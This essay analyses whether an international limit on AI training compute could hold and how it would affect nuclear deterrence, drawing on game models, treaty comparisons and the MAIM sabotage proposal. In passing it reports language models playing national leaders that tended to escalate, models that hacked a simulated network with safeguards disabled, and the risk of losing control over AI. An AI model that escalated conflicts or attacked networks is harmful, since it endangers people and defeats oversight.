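Growing stocks of chips could end an agreement even if algorithms didn't improve. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models two countries that stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research. Gan asks how long both would prefer this to racing.

The follower starts six months behind and gets 81% of its early progress from the leader's ideas. If the leader stops but the follower doesn't, the follower slows down as it gets closer because it has less left to copy, and it takes 12 months to catch up.

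Both countries keep adding chips during the pause. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research speed grows with the square root of computing power, so research capacity doubles every year. The later the follower starts cheating, the more chips it has to close the same gap. It would need 8.61 months if it started after one year of the pause, and 5.74 months if it started after two. This is the leader's response window, the time it has to discover the cheating and restart its own programme before the follower overtakes it.

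Gan gives each outcome a value to work out when cheating is worthwhile. Each country gets 2.5 points from a pause that holds, 1 from an open race, and 3.2 from cheating undetected until it is too late for its rival to respond. If the rival finds out in time, it restarts and both are back in the race, so the cheat gets 1 point instead of 2.5. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery reaches (3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1), or about 32%.

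A shorter window makes that chance more expensive to achieve. If inspectors discover secret programmes at an average rate of *m* a month, the chance of a discovery within *w* months is 1 − e<sup>−*mw*</sup>. For this to reach 32%, *m* × *w* must be at least 0.383. Monitoring costs each country 27 × *m* points, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 points it gains from pausing instead of racing. So *m* can be at most 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.0556. The shortest workable window is therefore:

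0.383 ÷ 0.0556 = 6.89 months

The follower's catch-up time falls to this critical window after 18.9 months. From then on, the monitoring needed to deter cheating would cost more than the pause is worth. Changing a single assumption can shift this date considerably.

| What changes | Last month in which both would cooperate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
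| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader and copies nothing | Never |
| The two are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

Matched safety research makes the pause safer and so more valuable to both sides. Gan's simulation suggests that it would cut the remaining risk of catastrophe by about a third, which shortens the critical window in the game to 5.44 months. With monitoring at half the cost, cooperation doesn't fail at month 31.8, because by then the follower could no longer catch up before the leader was due to restart at the end of Gan's 36-month pause, so the calculation no longer applies.

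### How much weight can the dates bear?

Gan acknowledges that many of the inputs are assumptions. The six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that writes scenarios about advanced AI. Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration. The model also gives the follower a fixed 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. If that window shrank too, cooperation could end at month 12.4.

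The growth of computing power is the easiest input to check. Gan's model assumes that it doubles every six months, but Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had been doubling about every nine months since 2024. With that slower rate, and the model refitted to the same lag and catch-up time, cooperation lasts until about month 27.

But the follower would cheat with all the chips it owned, including those it bought before the pause. Epoch AI estimated in November that the capacity to run AI agents, counting every chip sold to date, had grown 4.6-fold in a year. That is a doubling every five and a half months, which would bring the date forward to about month 17. The estimate covers running AI rather than training it, and Epoch AI expects the growth to slow. Doubling every six months is a reasonable assumption for now, though probably too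 fast for a pause that begins several years from now.

A treaty could also slow the shrinking of the response window. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets the council cap how many AI chips are made each year. If computing power stopped growing, the window would stop shrinking, unless better algorithms had the same effect as extra chips.

A more serious problem is that Gan sets a low standard for deterrence. A 32% chance of timely discovery makes cheating unattractive on average, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Reassuring a partner may require a much higher chance of discovery than deterring a cheat does, just as Healey thought allies were harder to convince than adversaries. To have a 95% chance of timely discovery at the start of the pause, each country would have to spend about 6.7 points on monitoring, more than four times what it gains from the agreement.

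The leader must also be willing to resume the race if the follower cheats. Gan's game assumes a 40% chance of catastrophe in a race, whereas a simulation of the AI Futures Project's scenario puts it at 80%. At 80%, a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart would not deter the follower. Six months of safety research would reduce the danger enough to make the threat believable, but cooperation would then last only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a much safer version, where a race carries a 28% risk, the threat is believable at once, but the pause is worth so little that neither side will pay for monitoring beyond the first few days. An agreement of this kind therefore needs both governments to see the race as dangerous, but not so dangerous that they would refuse to join it.

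In the model, being overtaken is also a decisive loss. But in Gan's own simulation, a leader that waited the full 36 months while the follower cheated would still be first to build AI better than the top human experts. Losing the lead temporarily matters only if the follower can use its time ahead, for example in a military confrontation.

### Plan A

Gan wrote the paper partly to test a plan that the AI Futures Project released in July 2026. The plan, *AI 2040*, describes a future in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, which in this scenario would otherwise arrive in 2030. They develop AI more slowly, pause in 2035 when it matches the best human experts, and restart in 2040. The project calls this Plan A because it recommends the plan but does not predict that it will happen. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the project also wants more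 openness from AI companies and power spread across more companies and countries.

Plan A rejects a permanent ban because, according to *A short summary of AI 2040*, a complete pause would almost certainly collapse within years or decades, and the longer it lasted, the more likely someone would be to develop superintelligence in secret. Scher and colleagues reply that five years might not be long enough to make AI safe. Both worries are reasonable, and Gan's model supports the worry that a pause would not last.

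*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, puts about 99% of AI computing power in large data centres that countries could declare. It estimates that the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add 1% or less to the price of each new data centre. If these figures are right, equipment would be a small part of the cost of an agreement, but they exclude inspectors, intelligence work and any secrets lost.

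The remaining 1% could still be a lot of chips. In the scenario, the world has the equivalent of about 200 million H100s at the start of 2029, and one version includes a secret project with 500,000. That project could reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in less than an hour and a half. Plan A therefore relies on the secret project falling behind much larger open ones. The AI Futures Project puts the chance that a secret project would succeed in its scenario below 10%. A reader of its blog objected that China might still gain from signing and cheating, because the agreement would slow the United States. China would gain this way only if it valued American delay more than the progress it would give up in its own open projects.

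Plan A tries to improve AI by adding chips instead of inventing better algorithms. The reason, according to *Additional research for Plan A*, is that a secret project could steal a new algorithm and use it immediately. Half a million chips are much harder to steal. But in Gan's model, adding chips during a pause shortens the response window. The extra chips would also be ready for a race if the deal broke down.

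One proposed remedy is for each country to hold a switch that disables the other's new data centres. Another is to build new data centres abroad, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the other side could destroy them without starting a world war. Either remedy would make breaking the agreement expensive, much as scrapping missiles does. But each government would have to trust its rival not to use the switch in an unrelated crisis, and Canada and Mongolia might not want to host such targets.

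Kokotajlo now favours starting with American regulation and then inviting China to match it, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026). As a rough estimate from Gan's figures, the United States could stop completely on its own for up to 12 months before a rival six months behind overtook it, but by the end it would have no time left to respond.

### How would a country leave?

Governments may hesitate to accept a limit if they don't know when it will end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at earlier treaties on weapons and the environment and found that none set specific conditions for ending the treaty altogether. Most say only how long they last and how a country can withdraw.

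| Agreement | How long it lasts | Notice to withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | At least 14 years | Two years |
| START | 15 years, then possible five-year extensions | Six months |
| New START | 10 years, with an extension of up to five | Three months |
| Draft by Scher and colleagues | No end date | 12 months |
| Finke's proposal | Five years to agree conditions for raising the limit, then a possible two-year extension | Four months |

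Conditions for raising the limit are hard to make both accurate and easy to check. A long period without AI accidents is easy to check, but it is weak evidence about the safety of the stronger systems that the limit has prevented. Someone who wanted to keep the limit could also cause accidents deliberately. An expert panel could examine the evidence more carefully, but governments might not accept its judgement of how much risk to take.

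Finke therefore recommends imposing the limit first and using the next five years to work out the conditions. A new organisation would propose them, and the governments would have to agree to them. If the governments failed to agree, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end. The danger of a fixed date is that developers who expect the limit to lapse will spend the last year preparing to race.

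Finke bases the four-month notice period on Epoch AI's finding that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about that long. If a country outside the agreement started building one, members would have time to leave and stay ahead. If there were no such country, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

Scher and colleagues want a country to give 12 months' notice before leaving, and to hand over or disable its large chip clusters. A government leaving in order to race would have good reason to refuse. Scher and colleagues point out that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept developing nuclear weapons despite sanctions. Four months is enough for the remaining countries to resume training if their chips still work. If they have destroyed their chips, four months may be just enough to put up a new building, and they would still have to find chips for it.

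## Would a limit on AI training compute weaken deterrence?

A limit on training compute would not remove any nuclear missiles, bombers or submarines. It could still affect deterrence, because better AI might help an attacker find those forces, cut them off from their commanders or shoot down the missiles they fired. Most of this is still a projection.

### What AI might do to a nuclear arsenal

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) describes how a country with a large lead in AI might become able to disarm a rival by the mid-2030s. He expects AI to take over most of the design and office work behind weapons, which he thinks could make the weapons ten times cheaper.

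| What AI might do | Shown by December 2026 | Projected |
|---|---|---|
| Find submarines | Radar satellites can pick up a moving submarine's wake in some conditions | Satellites and underwater drones follow every submarine at once |
| Find mobile missiles | Nothing public on the scale of a whole missile force | The same satellites follow every launcher |
| Attack command networks | AI models broke into a hardened simulation of a company network | AI delays or confuses the systems that warn of a nuclear attack |
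| Improve missile defence | No large cut in the cost of interceptors | Tens of thousands of cheap interceptors in orbit |
| Speed up weapons research | AI found weaknesses in cryptography used on the internet | New weapons arrive faster than a rival can answer them |

The firmest evidence is about computer networks. The UK AI Security Institute reported on 1 December 2026 that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed, with no human help. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The test was easier than a real attack because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models extra access. A military command network would have people watching it, and an attacker would need to disable it at the right moment. Pimpale thinks AI is unlikely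 to take over a rival's warning system but might find flaws that slow the system down or make officers doubt its information.

Submarines look safer. In an 80,000 Hours interview, summarised in *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, two security researchers explain that the ocean is vast and noisy, and that an attacker has to find every submarine at once. If a country has ten at sea and its rival has an independent 95% chance of locating each one, the rival locates all ten only about 60% of the time. Even at 99% each, the rival has about a one in ten chance of missing at least one, and a single submarine could destroy many cities. Countries can also protect mobile missiles by using decoys and tunnels, moving the missiles at night and attacking satellites.

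Pimpale's case for missile defence depends on cost. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the country building the defence cannot keep up. The country could keep up if AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000, but that is a hundredfold cut. The tenfold cut he predicts would only bring the interceptor's price down to $1 million, the same as the missile's.

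Even a tenfold cut in costs looks ambitious on Pimpale's own figures for two rocket companies. Research and office costs make up between half and two-thirds of their spending. If AI did all that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold cut, AI would also have to remove 70% to 80% of production costs. Pimpale argues that some of that reduction is possible, because a navigation device that sells for over $100,000 may contain parts worth a few thousand.

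The effect of a limit on research is harder to judge. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025), Generous, Cook and Pruet of Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, wrote that they knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority, but warned that other countries would hide one. They gave the example of code-breaking, where AI could generate and test a thousand new ideas in minutes for a few hundred dollars. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said these posed no immediate threat to the public, but the discovery makes the paper's wider projection harder to dismiss.

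### If one country stops alone

If the United States stopped training more capable models and China did not, American submarines would not immediately become easier to find. The danger would come later, if Chinese AI became good enough to design much better sensors and interceptors and China then had time to build them. On Gan's figures, a rival six months behind would need about a year just to catch up. A pause of a few months would therefore do little harm to nuclear deterrence, but one lasting many years could do a great deal. Cyberattacks are the exception, because China could use a model to break into a command network without building new satellites or missiles.

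A country that stops training stronger models also learns less about its own weaknesses. Generous and colleagues argue that no theory can predict what 100,000 AI agents working together might discover, so a government can only find out what its rivals could do by trying it first. Existing models could do some of this work, but they might miss what a stronger model would find.

Stopping alone also gives the rival little reason to stop. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes the view, held by supporters of racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), that each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. AGI here means AI at least as good as the best humans at every mental task. The middle column below gives the paper's illustrative values. The last column adds a 20% chance that any race ends in a disaster, such as a war or a loss of control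 over AI, which leaves both countries with −5.

| | On the racing view | With a 20% chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 each | 3 each |
| One races | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 2.2 for the racer, −1 for the other |
| Both race | 2 each | 0.6 each |

When the risk of disaster is included, a country that expects its rival to hold back does better by holding back too. But a country that expects its rival to race should still race, because 0.6 is better than −1. The risk therefore gives countries a reason to keep a mutual limit, but not to adopt one unilaterally. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may make sense against a rival that is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible, partly because each country can influence what the other does.

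### If both countries stop

Arms control can work even when one side gives up more, as the Soviet Union did when it gave up far more missiles under the INF Treaty. The usual objection to a mutual limit on training compute is that the leader would give up more. Pimpale doubts that a leading country would join a treaty that helps only the one behind, and says arms control has worked only when both sides made similar sacrifices. The United States, however, has its own reason to want a limit. It has no mobile land-based missiles and keeps most of its deployed warheads on submarines, so it would be badly hurt if a rival were first to make a breakthrough in finding submarines.

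A limit could also reward a country that cheats. To weaken nuclear deterrence, that country would have to turn its better model's ideas into satellites, drones and interceptors, and other countries could see many of these and respond. A secret project to attack command networks would be more worrying, because the country could use the results without building anything visible.

An open society might find it harder to cheat on a limit. To cheat, the American government would have to hide the project from Congress, journalists and thousands of company employees. China's government controls the press, and Generous and colleagues describe China's AI companies as tightly integrated with its army. The INF Treaty gives this worry some support, since Russia developed a banned missile while the treaty was in force. But inspectors who count chips depend less on leaks, and China's shortage of advanced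 chips would make a large secret project harder to equip.

The best argument that a mutual limit would strengthen deterrence is that it would give both countries more time to adapt their nuclear forces to new threats. The United States began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020, expects to finish it in 2031 and plans to use the class until late in the century. Even a modest change to a warhead usually takes about a decade. If AI greatly speeds up research, an attacker might discover a weakness in these forces long before the defender could fix it.

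Generous and colleagues suggest another answer, which is to prepare many different ways of retaliating so that no single discovery could block them all. They admit this could start an arms race. A training limit would reduce the need for these extra weapons, much as the ABM Treaty reduced the need for extra missiles to get through a defence.

A limit on training is still an imprecise way to protect submarines. Countries could go on building satellites and interceptors, which Pimpale suggests a treaty could cap directly. The limit also would not stop armies from using existing models in military decisions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes experiments in which five older language models, including GPT-4, played national leaders, and all of them tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly.

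### Attacking before it is too late

A country that expects a rival's AI to dominate it in a few years may prefer to fight now. Suppose it would lose 30 points in a war that stopped the rival, and 100 points if the rival dominated it. It does better to attack if it thinks the chance of domination is above 30%.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, point out that a rival of the United States might be unsure whether AI can give any country enough of an advantage to dominate others, whether the United States will get that advantage, and whether Washington would use it to threaten other countries' survival. Suppose the rival puts these chances at 60%, 70% and 80%. The chance of domination is then about 34%, and in this example the rival attacks. A limit on training compute that cut the second figure to 50% would lower the total to 24%, and the rival would wait.

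The example makes war look too attractive, because attacking a nuclear power could be nearly as bad as domination. If war meant losing 90 points, the rival would wait unless it was more than 90% sure of being dominated. Patell and Guest note that experts disagree widely about how likely such a war is.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND researcher Mazarr doubts that any single moment would force a rival to choose between war and defeat. He expects AI to improve in many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, and thinks its discoveries will take years to turn into usable advantages. But he accepts that governments might act on their fears even if the fears were wrong.

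### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed turning this fear into a kind of deterrence. They expected great powers to sabotage any AI project that threatened to give a rival a decisive advantage. If every government expected such sabotage, none would dare to try for dominance. They called the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The sabotage would begin with covert interference in training and could escalate to cyberattacks and then to physical attacks on data centres.

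MAIM is a form of deterrence by denial because the threat is to make the AI project fail, though its name recalls mutual assured destruction. If it worked, it would limit AI development without a treaty.

Critics doubt that governments could agree on what should trigger an attack. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) suggests one trigger, a huge fleet of AIs designing the next generation of AI without human involvement. MIRI, which published the draft treaty on training, objects in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that AI takes over research gradually, so a rival could approach this point without clearly reaching it. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* contrasts this gradual change with a nuclear attack, which is an obvious trigger.

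AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that a government may also be unable to see how far its rival's AI has advanced. Hendrycks and his co-authors hoped that the threat of sabotage would persuade rivals to allow inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a government needs to see dangerous work before it can credibly threaten to stop it.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without precise limits. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested how destructive it would have to be. The comparison does not help MAIM much, because even a small chance of nuclear retaliation is frightening, while a small chance of losing some data centres may seem worth taking.

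Sabotage might also fail to stop a determined rival. According to MIRI, the Stuxnet computer worm probably affected only 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. If a similar attack disabled 11% of an AI project's chips, a 100-day training run would take about 112 days. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit the other's hundreds of AI sites without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the largest data centres are too big and hot to put underground easily, and that a country forced to protect them would have less to spend on research. If they are right, MAIM could slow a rival even without deterring it.

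The most serious objection is that MAIM could start the war it is meant to prevent. Mazarr and two colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other obsessively and may misread what it sees. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that countries have usually committed sabotage during wartime, so destroying data centres in peacetime would be a dramatic step. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the AI race would create these dangers even without MAIM.

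"Superintelligence Strategy", which describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), is right that governments would spy on each other and prepare cyberattacks anyway. But MAIM depends on both sides leaving their data centres open to attack. Whichever side struck first could keep its own data centres and pull ahead, so the arrangement has some of the problems of vulnerable missile silos. The country that lost its data centres could still retaliate with nuclear weapons, which makes a first strike less tempting but also means the conflict could end in nuclear war.

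Mazarr would instead have both countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and would disperse and protect data centres. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience over racing or restricting the pace of AI. Dispersal would make a training limit harder to check, because inspectors can count chips most easily at a few large sites. MIRI wants earlier and more visible triggers for a response, such as making advanced chips or gathering them in large data centres. A training limit would provide such triggers, though governments would still have to decide whether to respond to violations with force.

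### Promising not to use a lead

A leading country could keep developing AI but promise not to use it to threaten other countries' survival. Patell and Guest call this restraint. They see two main difficulties in making such a promise believable. AI might make the country so powerful that penalties that would deter it today no longer do, and its leaders or their intentions might change.

Spending money to show good intentions does not solve either problem. A government that secretly planned to dominate its rivals would have even more to gain than a peaceful one from avoiding an early war, so it would pay just as readily. A penalty for breaking the promise works better, but it must be at least as large as the gain from breaking it. In the paper's model, if domination is worth 80 points to an aggressive government, the penalty must be at least 80. Damage to its reputation would probably fall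 well short of that.

The United States could increase the penalty for attacking a rival by keeping many of its AI chips abroad and using them remotely. If it attacked, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. A country with a huge military advantage might take them back, but it would then have to attack two places at once. Patell and Guest also suggest giving Congress more control over first strikes and designing weapons that can fire only in response to an attack.

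The rules could be built into the chips themselves. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes chips with a second processor that checks or restricts how people use them. Rival blocs could each build the tamper-proof casing for the other's chips, so neither would have a reason to leave a weakness in it. But a rival would also want to know that the United States had no unrestricted models or weapons elsewhere, so the strongest promises would need many of the same inspections as a training limit.

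A weaker promise may be enough if the rival is already unsure about the danger. In the earlier example, the rival attacked because it saw a 34% chance of domination. If American promises reduced the chance that Washington would misuse its advantage from 80% to 60%, the chance of domination would fall to about 25%, and the rival would wait. The promise might need to last only until the rival caught up.

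### Would building chips to trade start the race?

A government might want to build more computing power before the talks so that it had more to give up. But a data centre starts working immediately, whereas a missile can sit unused during the talks. If research speed grows with the square root of computing power, as Gan assumes, 50% more chips would make research about 22% faster. AI that would have taken 12 months to develop would take less than ten. The rival would have less time to negotiate and more reason to build chips of its own or sabotage the new ones.

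The extra chips might not add much leverage either. Companies already build data centres because customers pay to use them, so China expects American capacity to grow whether or not Washington wants something to trade. In Schelling's terms, the United States wants this capability regardless of what its rival does, so it would be reluctant to accept a limit.

The ability to expand would be a safer bargaining chip. A government could prepare sites and power supplies for new data centres and offer to leave them empty. This would show the rival what might follow if the talks failed, and it would not speed up research in the meantime. But the prepared sites would make it easier to break out of an agreement, so inspectors would have to keep watching them.

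### When each answer holds

| Circumstances | Likely effect of a training limit on nuclear deterrence |
|---|---|
| AI does not make it much easier to destroy retaliatory forces or disable their command networks | Little effect |
| AI could do this, and both countries can detect cheating in time to respond | Stronger |
| AI could do this, but one country can cheat without the other noticing | Weaker for the country that complies |
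| One country stops alone for a few months | Probably little effect |
| One country stops alone for years while its rival turns better AI into weapons | Weaker for the country that stops |

Governments have some time to negotiate over submarine tracking and missile defence, because submarines still look hard to find and a large missile defence would take years to build. They have less time to protect command networks. A limit on future training would not remove the hacking ability of existing models, so governments need to strengthen those networks whether or not they agree to a limit.
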